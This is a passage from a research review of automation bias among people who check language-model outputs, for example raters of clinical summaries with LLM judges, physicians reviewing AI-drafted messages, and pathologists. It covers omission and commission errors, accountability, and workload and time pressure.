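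In direct rating, the summary is the only machine output the rater sees. A rater who trusts the 5 mg figure makes a commission error, or something very close to one, by accepting a machine's wrong claim when contrary evidence was available. Approving a summary that leaves out the allergy is different, because the summary makes no claim about it and no aid was supposed to flag the omission. This mistake would resemble an omission error if the rater assumed that the summary would mention anything important, because the rater would then be relying on it as an operator relies on an alert that fails to sound.

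Suppose an LLM judge also checks the summary and reports no problems. If the rater would otherwise have opened the record but skipped it because the judge raised no flag, both failures are omission errors. The wrong dose changes from a commission error to an omission error, even though the summary and the rater's verdict are the same, because the rater is now relying on the absence of a flag instead of the summary's figure.

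Whether a rater's mistake is an omission or a commission error also depends on the judge's wording. If the judge returns an empty list of flags and the rater misses a problem in the summary, that is an omission error. If the judge wrongly states that the dose and allergies match the record and the rater approves the summary because of it, that is a commission error. "No problems found" is ambiguous, since raters might treat it as either the absence of a warning or advice to approve.

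| | No judge | Judge returns no flags | Judge states that the summary is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater accepts the wrong dose | Commission error, if the rater relied on the summary's figure | Omission error, if silence replaced a check | Commission error, if the statement replaced a check |
| Rater accepts the missing allergy | Missing content that the rater did not notice | Omission error, if silence replaced a check | Commission error, if the statement replaced a check |

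A judge can also flag something that is correct. If it wrongly reported an error in another drug's dose and the rater changed that dose, the change would be the most straightforward kind of commission error.

In half of the stories in Skitka's reactor study, the operator asked the computer to check every system again, and it explicitly reported that all was well while the gauges showed overheating. Students tended to believe the gauges over the computer. A rater with the patient's allergy list open beside the judge's report might likewise believe the list over the report. The rater in the example never opened the record, so they had nothing to check the all-clear against.

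### Three meanings of "omission"

The missing allergy illustrates three things that people now call omissions. The summary leaves out the allergy, the rater doesn't notice that it is missing, and the rater doesn't check because no tool flagged it. Mosier and Skitka's term "omission error" covers only the third.

Medical research on language models mostly uses "omission" to mean missing content. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* gathered 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. It contrasts "errors of omission" with "errors of commission" (hallucinations, or invented content). The physicians reported missing information more often than hallucinations, but that finding is about the summaries and has no bearing on whether people are more likely to miss a problem or to follow bad advice.

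Missing content seems to be a common fault in AI-written clinical notes. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe a test of AI scribes, which draft a note from a conversation between doctor and patient. Two scribes produced 44 drafts. Errors appeared in 31 of them, 127 in total, and missing content was the most common type. But a person writing the note might also have left that content out. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one invention in 50 drafts, then compared them with 36 notes on the same cases, written by six physicians without the model. In 21 of the 36, the physician had left out the same item. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items were minor. The invention described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and all but the least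 experienced of the six physicians removed it from the draft.

LLM judges are poor at detecting missing content, so the absence of a flag is least informative for omissions, where raters may need the most help. In *One note in three* (2026), judges distinguishing faulty clinical notes from clean ones scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A purpose-built multi-stage method caught 24.6% of notes with missing content and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. A single prompt written by an optimiser caught 36.9%, including 58.9% of the omissions graded critical, but wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes.

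Suppose half of a clinic's notes lack something they should contain. If the multi-stage method raises no flag on a note, the chance that something is missing falls only from 50% to 44%. With the optimised prompt, it falls to 40%. A rater who treats the lack of a flag as a completed check would give it far too much weight. The rater would have better grounds for relying on the judge about the wrong dose.

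### Do people find missing content harder to spot?

Biro and Ratwani suggest that missing content can be harder to spot than incorrect content. This seems plausible, since nothing on the page draws attention to an omission, but their experiment with physicians doesn't show it (*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025).

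In the experiment, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. One had a typing error in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to convey how urgent a possible blood clot was. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses to a parent whose child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

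Twenty physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of them failed to fix each faulty draft. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, and that only five physicians flagged a missing warning about ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

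Human reviewers caught inaccuracies and omissions at nearly the same rate, which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises as a quarter to a third. On this basis, the paper suggests that human reviewers, unlike LLM judges, are no more likely to miss omissions than inaccuracies, but it warns that the comparison is only indicative.

A study with twenty physicians and four faulty drafts is too small to show that the two types of error are equally hard to catch. If 5 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%, and if 7 of 20 do, from about 18% to 57%. The study could easily miss a real difference of 20 percentage points. Recruiting more physicians would narrow these ranges but would not fix the more basic problem that each type is represented by only one or two messages. The error in the ketoacidosis reply may have been hard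 to catch because it was an omission, or because ketoacidosis can look like a stomach bug.

The blood-clot draft also shows that the types overlap, because a reply that tells someone with a possible clot to book a routine appointment both gives wrong advice and omits a warning. Biro and Ratwani describe the draft as misstating the urgency of the risk, which sounds like an inaccuracy, while Medical Economics describes a failure to recognise urgent signs, which sounds like an omission.

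The experiment supports the conclusion that physicians often let faulty drafts through, including dangerous ones. It can't show how many of those faults they missed because of the drafts, because no physicians answered the same messages without one. Some might have overlooked the ketoacidosis anyway. Biro and Ratwani list automation bias as one possible explanation, alongside confirmation bias, complacency and the tendency to fix on an expected diagnosis, and the results fit all four.

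### Disagreeing with a wrong judge

In the physicians' task, the only machine output was the draft. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in an LLM judge's advice, so their experiment is a case of assisted rating. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the judge's score and reasons for every item, said how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The participants read the judge's written reasons, but they were rating videos rather than text.

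Dong and colleagues replaced some of the judge's scores with ones at least two points too high or too low. They told the experts that the judge could be wrong, but not that they had altered any scores. After they discarded unsuitable cases, 26 planted errors remained, 9 too high and 17 too low. They counted an error as caught when an expert rated agreement with the judge at 1 or 2 out of 5.

Experts caught 51% of the judge's over-praise and 40% of its over-criticism (44% overall), and disagreed with 10% of its correct scores. In signal detection theory, the overall figures correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.13 and a criterion of about +0.72, meaning that the experts could tell good advice from bad but needed a lot of evidence before they objected.

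The 11-point gap is weak evidence that experts resist undeserved praise better than undeserved criticism, because it rests on only 9 and 17 examples. The gap could also come from a difference in error size between the two sets, since experts caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. It also doesn't correspond to the difference between omission and commission. The judge gave an explicit score and a reason every time, so an expert who went along with either kind of planted error was following wrong advice.

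Experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the judge's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it, but an expert who has scored a video sensibly and then sees a bad score from the judge has no reason to change their own. Because revisions were rare, both the planted errors and the judge's correct scores had limited influence on the final ratings.

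The order of the task probably helped, because the experts had settled on a score before they saw the judge's and could keep it without effort. A rater who sees the judge's score first has no earlier opinion to keep. The catch rates may therefore be a better guide to ordinary assisted rating than the small number of revisions, although they also come from people who had already formed a view.

### Questions that make an answer feel checked

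Assistants sometimes ask clarifying questions to learn a user's preferences before answering. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that people paid more attention to the parts of an answer that the model had not raised with them in these questions. If an aid's silence makes people less watchful, they might have been expected to pay less attention to those parts.

The study's 180 participants each handled three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For each decision, a written brief set three firm requirements, and the assistant's answer had a paragraph on each requirement. The assistant first asked half of the participants about two of the three topics. Everyone received one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In the smart lock task, for example, the brief required installation within a week.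 A faulty answer followed the participant's wish to install the lock themselves but recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the fault by comparing the answer with the brief, which stayed on the screen.

Among people who had answered questions, 72% accepted the faulty paragraph when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 59% when it concerned the other topic. They named the fault in a written request 23% of the time for topics the assistant had asked about and 37% of the time for the other topic. The questions seem to have reassured people, who may have felt that installation, for example, was settled because they had discussed it with the assistant.

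Zheng and colleagues offer a second explanation. Paragraphs on topics the assistant asked about matched the participant's own choice, while the paragraph on the remaining topic followed a preference the software picked at random. People may have read that paragraph more closely because it suited them less. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every question participants answered also shaped the paragraph that followed.

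Clarifying questions also changed how people treated whole answers. Participants who received them spent less time reading an answer (an average of 55 seconds, against 81 for those who did not) and accepted more answers unchanged, both faulty (52% against 39%) and correct (76% against 61%). If every request for a change counts as a rejection, sensitivity was about the same with questions (0.66) as without (0.56), while the criterion was higher with questions (0.38 against 0). By this measure, the questions made people more lenient but no worse at telling good answers from bad. The measure is rough because people could also request changes as a matter of taste, and those who had already stated their preferences did so less often.

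Some participants accepted faults that they said they had noticed. At the end, the researchers explained each planted fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. In 24% of the cases where participants said yes, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged. Hindsight may have inflated these reports. If the reports are even partly accurate, commission errors arose in two ways, as in the scenario studies, with some people missing the conflict and others seeing it but letting it stand.

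How easily people can reach the evidence also matters. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues compared answers that broke a requirement in the brief with answers that misreported a source. Six people identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error. People had to open the source to find the factual error, and in the main experiment participants opened sources for fewer than half of the answers. They seem to have missed the error because they didn't check the source, rather than because they saw the evidence and discounted it, although a pilot of this size can only be suggestive.

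### The missing comparison

None of these three experiments can show an omission effect of the kind Skitka measured. All the physicians had drafts. The control group in the clarifying-question experiment received no questions but still received the model's answer. The experts who rated videos scored them once without the judge, but no group scored them twice without it, so practice could explain some of the changes between rounds.

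The experts' unaided round shows why the comparison is necessary. One video wrongly placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct before they saw any advice, and the judge flagged the mistake. If the judge had not flagged it and the experts had seen its report first, an investigator could easily have attributed their error to the judge, even though they would have made it anyway.

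Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment included people who worked without help. The fact-checker's mistakes could cause commission errors, but it produced evidence or a verdict for every sentence, so the experiment did not test what happens when an aid reports nothing.

The closest test of whether people miss problems that an automated aid doesn't flag comes from programming. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) recorded 29 professional developers for more than 50 hours as they looked for problems in programs, with or without a review written by a language model. Those with the review concentrated on the lines it mentioned instead of searching elsewhere. They found more minor problems than developers without it, but not a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time.

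The shift in attention fits an omission effect, but the counts of problems found don't establish one. Developers with the model's review did not find a larger number of serious problems than those without it, but the counts don't show that they found fewer. Comparing the share of problems missing from the model's review that each group found would settle the question. Code is also easier to search than most prose because a reviewer can go through it line by line.

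For clinical summaries, the equivalent experiment would give two groups of raters the same summaries and patient records, but show only one group the LLM judge's flags. Some summaries would contain a wrong dose or a missing allergy that the judge did not flag. The difference between the groups' catch rates on those summaries would measure the omission effect, and comparing the wrong doses with the missing allergies would show whether the effect is larger for missing content. The experiment would also need summaries where the judge flagged a real fault, so that raters had a reason to rely on it, and some with no faults, to distinguish raters who are better at detecting faults from those who are only stricter.

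## Accountability

In Skitka's flight task, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. If people check less because they feel less responsible when a machine helps, making them answer for their decisions might get them to check more. Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify one's judgement to someone.

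Accountability differs from responsibility, although people often use the words interchangeably. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes responsibility as an obligation and accountability as being prepared to explain oneself. A nurse whose job includes checking drug charts is responsible for checking them, and is also accountable if a pharmacist may ask how the nurse decided a chart was correct.

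People can be accountable for process, which means explaining how they reached a judgement, such as which sources they opened and what they made of them, or for outcome, which means answering for whether the judgement was right. People who know in advance that they must justify a judgement can still change how they make it, but those who find out afterwards can only defend it.

### When having to justify a judgement helps

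Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock published the standard review of the experiments in 1999. As Wilkins summarises it, accountability usually helped most when people knew about it before deciding and did not know what their audience thought. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said that for accountability to help, people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

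The effect of accountability depends on whether people know their audience's views, because agreeing takes less effort than thinking. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 article by Tetlock, people who knew the audience's views moved towards them and thought no more deeply than before. Those who did not know kept their own views but reasoned in more complex ways, apparently to prepare for objections. A rater who knows that the manager thinks the team rejects too many outputs can stay out of trouble by approving, while one who doesn't know the manager's views has more reason to read the output.

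People who are held accountable only after a bad decision tend to become defensive. The same summary cites experiments by Barry Staw in which people who had to account for a failing course of action committed themselves to it further. Staw and Frederick Fox found this most among decision-makers with little job security who faced a sceptical board. Raters could react similarly. A rater whose manager demands a written defence of 200 past approvals has a motive to justify them and little motive to look for mistakes.

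Professionals also adapt to their audience. In *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Wilkins reports that, in Tetlock's early work, accountable people gave less weight than others to the first information they received. Accountability might therefore reduce the influence of an LLM judge's score on raters who see it before reading the output. But Tetlock's participants were judging evidence about people, not machine advice.

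According to Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, evaluating people on their judgement process (process accountability) has improved performance in a range of tasks, while evaluating them on outcomes has mostly had negative side effects. They add that the advantage of process accountability may be limited to tasks where people must weigh and combine all the information. Scoring an essay for overall quality requires this, whereas comparing a warfarin dose in a summary with the dose in the record only requires reading the right line.

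Results from a long forecasting tournament are more favorable to outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), forecasters accountable for both process and outcome were more accurate than those accountable for process alone, and shared knowledge better than those accountable for outcome alone. Forecasters cannot succeed by guessing their audience's opinion because their forecasts are checked against events, but raters seldom have such an independent standard.

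### Students and pilots in simulated flights

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and showed less automation bias. Wilkins reports that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors. He cites a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss with the same result, and found no other published studies of accountability and automation.

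The students in this experiment were held accountable largely for outcomes, which Hoffmann and colleagues' summary suggests does little good. It may have worked here because the gauges were always accurate and easy to read, so a student who wanted to be right only had to look at them. In such a task, accountability for the result and accountability for the process require almost the same behaviour. They require different behaviour when a rater can open every source and still misunderstand it.

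By contrast, making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in Mosier and colleagues' 1998 study, which defined automation bias. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. In an earlier report on two groups, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues likewise found less automation bias among people who perceived themselves as accountable.

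The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the pilots' feelings of accountability, so the result for those feelings is correlational. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, even if the feeling doesn't cause the checking. Suppose that 40 of 100 pilots are careful and catch 80% of faults, and the other 60 catch 50%, regardless of what they are told or how accountable they feel. If 30 of the careful pilots and 15 of the others say they feel accountable, those 45 will catch 70% of faults on average and the remaining 55 will catch about 55%. The gap is about 15 points, even though accountability has no effect.

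Checking their instruments could also have made pilots feel more accountable, rather than the reverse. Pilots' accounts of their decisions need caution in any case, because they often "remembered" cues they expected but that had not been there.

Accountability may still affect pilots even though the manipulation failed. Airline pilots already answer to employers and regulators for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. Kupfer and colleagues mention an earlier observation by Skitka's group that participants expect researchers to evaluate them regardless of the instructions. If the control group already feels watched, the experiment compares two accountable groups. An experiment with paid raters would have the same problem if they assume that someone checks their work.

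### Choosing job applicants

Kupfer and colleagues compared a reminder of responsibility with a warning about system errors. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, imagined that they worked in human resources and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The applicants were rated by a dashboard that participants could take for AI. For each job, it overrated two people who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these mistakes only by leaving the overview and opening the applicants' individual pages.

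All participants read a description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that they must check all relevant information. Another read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. This last instruction comes close to process accountability announced in advance.

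| Average per participant | Description only (28 people) | Warned about errors (33) | Told they were responsible (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

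The warning led people to open significantly more detail pages for the first job and more transcripts of applicants' chatbot conversations for the second. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking. Neither instruction significantly improved the choices, though people who had read the warning rated their own decisions higher than the control group rated theirs. A newer study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), reports that warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's biases.

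These results don't rule out an effect of responsibility. The responsible group opened 2.15 more detail pages than the control group for the first job, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.90 fewer to 8.20 more. That range includes the warning's effect of 6.86. There was also little room for better choices, since the control group already picked more than four of the five suitable applicants.

Participants did take in the instruction, because the responsible group agreed more than the control group that they had checked the dashboard out of a sense of responsibility (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). But the instruction didn't name anyone who would hear their reasons. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt more responsible for the outcome than for the process, and earlier research found responsibility for the outcome less helpful. Alternatively, the warning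 may have given people more useful information, since they learned from it that the dashboard could be wrong, while the legal reminder was about their duty.

### What raters of model outputs face

Academic studies describe some of the conditions that raters work under, though conditions at commercial labelling firms may differ. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), 161 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, rated human and AI answers to people seeking advice. Participants needed at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more. The researchers paid $8 an hour, asked for written comments naming one specific change, and excluded anyone who spent less than 15 seconds on more than half of the rating screens. Jain and colleagues also paid raters by the hour in their fact-checking experiment. They explained the purpose of the work, hoping to motivate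 the raters, and warned them that the AI fact-checker could be wrong.

Whether such conditions amount to accountability depends on several premises, which can fail separately.

To be held accountable, a rater must be identifiable. A platform can use an account number to link an anonymous rater to a judgement and withhold future work, but the number doesn't give the rater an audience they know and respect. Wilkins tested whether accountability needs an authority figure in the room, using 40 people who played a computer game with an automated partner. He told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in the player's and the partner's scores, but not in the combined score or in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The differences may have come from expecting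 an interview or just from knowing that someone was recording their behaviour.

Raters must also expect someone to examine their judgements. Approval rates give them some reason to expect this, and announced spot checks give them a better one. A minimum viewing time does not, since a rater can satisfy it by leaving the page open. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a stricter kind of spot check, in which an organisation puts mistakes into AI advice to see whether users notice, then warns those who don't. It also proposes an experiment to test whether drills reduce over-reliance. One group would receive AI help, and another would receive the same help plus altered advice on one or two unscored questions.

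Most quality control doesn't meet the next condition in the definition, that raters expect to give reasons. A spot check compares a rater's verdict with a reference answer, and nobody asks how the rater reached that verdict. A written comment is closer to a justification, but a comment that suggests how to improve an answer doesn't explain the score, and the rater has no reason to expect a reply. Under a strict reading of the definition, these raters are monitored more than they are accountable, although a looser reading would count spot checks as making them accountable for outcomes.

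Whether a bonus counts as accountability also depends on the definition. *The social context of accountability*, a thesis on people who rate others' job performance, separates "interpersonal accountability", in which raters expect feedback on their justifications, from "reward accountability", in which they expect a reward. A bonus creates only the second kind because it requires no explanation, so the null effect of the bonus offered by Recchia and colleagues is weak evidence about accountability. Participants with and without the bonus also expected an AI to study their stated reasons, and the most useful in either group might be invited to more exclusive studies, so the bonus added only money. Incentives may still work in other tasks. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that performance pressure improved people's use of AI advice when they judged whether hotel reviews were genuine.

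### Does scoring agreement reward conformity?

Even a rater who meets all these conditions may not think more carefully, because the benefit of accountability also depends on not knowing what the audience wants to hear. A common objection to agreement scores is that they reveal this. Suppose only 30% of raters notice a subtle fault in a summary, and a platform scores each rater on agreement with another rater chosen at random. A rater who has found the fault will agree with the other rater 30% of the time by rejecting the summary and 70% by accepting it. A rater who wants a good score should therefore accept a summary they know to be wrong.

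The objection is strongest when other raters supply the standard and most of them share a bias. If an LLM judge supplies it, a rater can earn a perfect score by copying the judge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, similarly notes that in experiments, how often people agree with AI advice does not show whether they were right to agree.

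Standards based on human labels can also reflect a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers supplied more than 7,000 labels for subjective tasks, some of them after seeing a language model's suggestion. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers graded a model against these assisted labels, its F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) was up to 0.56 higher on some labels than when they graded it against unassisted ones. A rater whose pay depended on matching the assisted labels would therefore have an incentive to defer to the model.

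The objection mostly does not apply to planted errors, because when experts have established that an output is wrong, a rater who matches the expected answer is also right. The objection is therefore more about where the right answer comes from than about scoring outcomes. The forecasting tournament is consistent with this, since its standard did not depend on anyone's opinion. Raters can still learn to recognise planted errors, however, and may then check carefully only for that kind of fault.

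Accountability creates a different risk in assisted rating, because the LLM judge's critique gives the rater an excuse. In an online sales-forecasting experiment, Aschauer found that experienced managers used advice mainly to share responsibility when that was possible, and otherwise mainly to be accurate. They preferred to share blame with human advisers unless they saw algorithms as socially competent. An LLM judge that explains its verdicts in fluent prose might seem socially competent. A rater who expects to explain an approval could then have a stronger reason to follow the judge, unless the reviewer makes clear that the judge's verdict is not enough justification.

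### No experiment found with language-model text

Searches of research databases and the web found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varied accountability while people judged text from a language model. The closest studies either varied something else or only recorded how accountable people said they felt.

Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered two experiments of about 400 people each, due to end in December 2027. Participants predict demand for products from two numbers, and all but one group also see an AI's forecast. In the first experiment, some participants are told that they are responsible for the AI's errors, and others that an outside analytics team is. The second will separately test the effects of who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI. The main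 measure is how much weight participants give the AI's forecast. For example, someone who first predicts 100, sees a forecast of 140 and settles on 130 has given it a weight of 0.75. The experiments also measure accuracy. They should help show which part of accountability matters, but checking a forecast takes far less reading than checking a page of text.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied a task closer to rating language-model outputs. They gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which was either too harsh or too lenient and was attributed to either a person or an AI. They did not vary whether the experts had to justify their corrections.

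*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) asked 51 peer reviewers whether AI feedback had reduced their sense of accountability. Their average answer was 3.63 on a seven-point scale, not significantly different from the neutral 4. This result does not show that AI feedback reduced their sense of accountability, but the answers varied widely, and nobody measured whether reviewers who felt accountable caught more mistakes.

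People who answer to clients describe checking AI text. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), workers in small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses said a draft became valuable mainly once they had made it safe to send out. They checked it, traced where its claims came from and did not use AI for some tasks. The interviews had no comparison group, so the workers might have been just as careful with drafts that no client would see. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (October 2026) still presents the link between accountability and checking as a proposition to test. It predicts the strongest effect when teachers expect competent people to ask about their reasoning, and a weaker or defensive one when the audience seems symbolic, punitive or interested only in outcomes.

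The flight results justify trying accountability with raters, but not assuming that it works before someone tests it. In a useful test, researchers would tell some raters that a reviewer whose opinion they don't know will ask them to explain a few of their verdicts, tell others that their pay depends on agreement, and tell the rest neither. Each group would rate some outputs with an LLM judge's verdict and comparable outputs without it. Without that comparison, a drop in errors could mean that accountable raters work harder at everything while the judge influences them as much as before.

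The test would also need plenty of correct outputs, because raters who expect blame for missed errors but not for false rejections can protect themselves by rejecting more outputs, whether or not they contain errors.

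## Workload, time pressure and the difficulty of checking

Accountability can give raters a reason to check, but they also need the time and attention to do it. Researchers often use "workload" for anything that strains either one, and the term covers four demands.

A competing task draws attention away from the item, as when a rater answers colleagues' messages while reviewing summaries. A time limit caps how long the rater can spend on an item, even if the rater has no other task. The effort of checking depends on the item. Comparing one dose with a one-page record takes seconds, while deciding whether a legal memo applies the right precedent might take an expert an hour. Researchers use the term "verification complexity" for how much reading, knowledge and reasoning it takes to check an output. Rejecting an item can also create extra work, such as filling in a form or supplying the right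 answer.

A rater who must write a paragraph to reject an output but can accept it with a click has a reason to accept doubtful outputs, however much time is available. In signal detection terms, this extra work should raise the criterion for rejecting an output, while the other demands could also lower sensitivity, the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones.

### Competing tasks and hard checks

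In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to how people divide their attention. They report that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. People watch the automated task less because it appears to run without them, while the manual tasks stop if nobody does them. On this account, someone whose only task is to monitor the automation should do it fairly well.

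Skitka's flight task had the conditions for this kind of complacency, because students had to steer with a joystick while watching the gauges. But their steering didn't improve with the aid, as it might have if the aid had let them shift attention from the gauges to the joystick. Extra attention may do little for steering, though. The experiment also can't show whether the competing task was necessary, since every student had one.

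Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed research to see whether automation bias depends on doing several tasks at once, as most researchers in the field believed. From 890 papers, they kept 40 in which people could both check the automation and do the task by hand; six of these were from health care. They rated how complex each task was to verify. Automation bias also appeared when people did a single task, typically when they had to diagnose a problem rather than monitor a system and when checking was complex.

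Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias is associated with cognitive load, the demand a task places on a person's limited capacity to hold and process information. Several simple tasks or one difficult check can create a high load. This would explain why pilots and diagnosticians make similar errors in very different working conditions.

However, the review compares tasks from different experiments, and diagnostic and monitoring tasks differ in more than the effort of checking. Few of the studies reported whether people with the aid did significantly worse than a control group. A better test would vary the difficulty within one task and include people without an aid.

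### Longer lists and interruptions

In Lyell's prescribing experiment, each of the 120 medical students worked through nine patient scenarios, three without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with faulty ones. Some scenarios listed three drugs and three other facts about the patient, such as allergies or test results. Others listed eight drugs and nine other facts, which gave students many more possible conflicts to consider. The rest used the shorter list, but the system interrupted students while they were reading about a drug and made them find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before they could continue.

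| Scenario | Dangerous drug missed, no alerts | Dangerous drug missed, faulty alerts | Safe drug withheld, no alerts | Safe drug withheld, faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Short list, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Long list | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Faulty alerts caused many errors in every version, but neither the longer list nor the interruption made the harm worse. The alerts raised the share of students who missed the dangerous drug by 33 percentage points on a short list and 27 points on a long one. If anything, this difference is evidence against the idea that load strengthens the bias.

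Lyell and colleagues suspect that their long lists were not hard enough, since students without alerts missed the dangerous drug about as often on short lists as on long ones. They also point out that half-finished orders stayed on the screen during the interruption, so students could easily resume them. Bailey and Scerbo had earlier found an effect with a different kind of difficulty. People in their experiment monitored either gauges with the danger zone marked or raw numbers whose critical values they had to remember, and they did worse with the numbers.

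Two later papers analysed other data from the same experiment, so the three papers together are one piece of evidence. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) used logs of how students consulted the drug reference. Students checked less when they had alerts. In scenarios where they opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no alerts, 27% with faulty alerts and 18% with correct ones. Fewer students opened the page on the dangerous drug when the alerts were faulty than when there were none. Checking did not always prevent errors, since 46% of the students who consulted the page that contradicted a false alert still withheld the safe drug.

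Students also read less about each drug when the list was longer. They spent 34% of their time on the reference with a short list and 20% with a long one. Given the median time per scenario, that is very roughly 18 seconds of reading per drug with a short list and 8 seconds with a long one. Yet they were about as likely to open the page on the dangerous drug in either case. They may have known enough to guess which drugs needed looking up, so that most of the reading they skipped was about harmless ones.

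The remaining paper examined whether high cognitive load caused the errors. According to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, students found the long lists more demanding, which weakens the explanation that the long lists were too easy. But the students who missed dangerous drugs had experienced less load than those who caught them. This could be because load is partly a result of checking. A student who opens three reference pages and compares them with the patient's history works harder than one who waits for an alert. Low load may therefore mean that someone has left the checking to the machine, and a simple correlation between load and errors can mislead in either direction.

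### Ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested a time limit on 28 people who work in pathology, about half of them with more than 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They first did this alone and, two weeks later, repeated it on the same images with an AI's estimates shown. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working image model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

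Laboratories need to know whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of a sample before they run one type of DNA test. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25% and the expert switched to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate on that side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without. In another 29 assessments, a correct AI estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one.

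The identical counts don't rule out an effect of time pressure. With 280 assessments in each condition, they could easily occur even if the true rates differed by about four percentage points in either direction, which is a large difference compared with a rate of 7%. The rate is also hard to interpret because nobody estimated the same images twice without the AI. Experts' by-eye estimates of these images vary from one occasion to the next, so some of the 38 might have crossed the line anyway.

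Experts relied on the AI more when they were short of time. The average weight they gave to its estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end at 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it.

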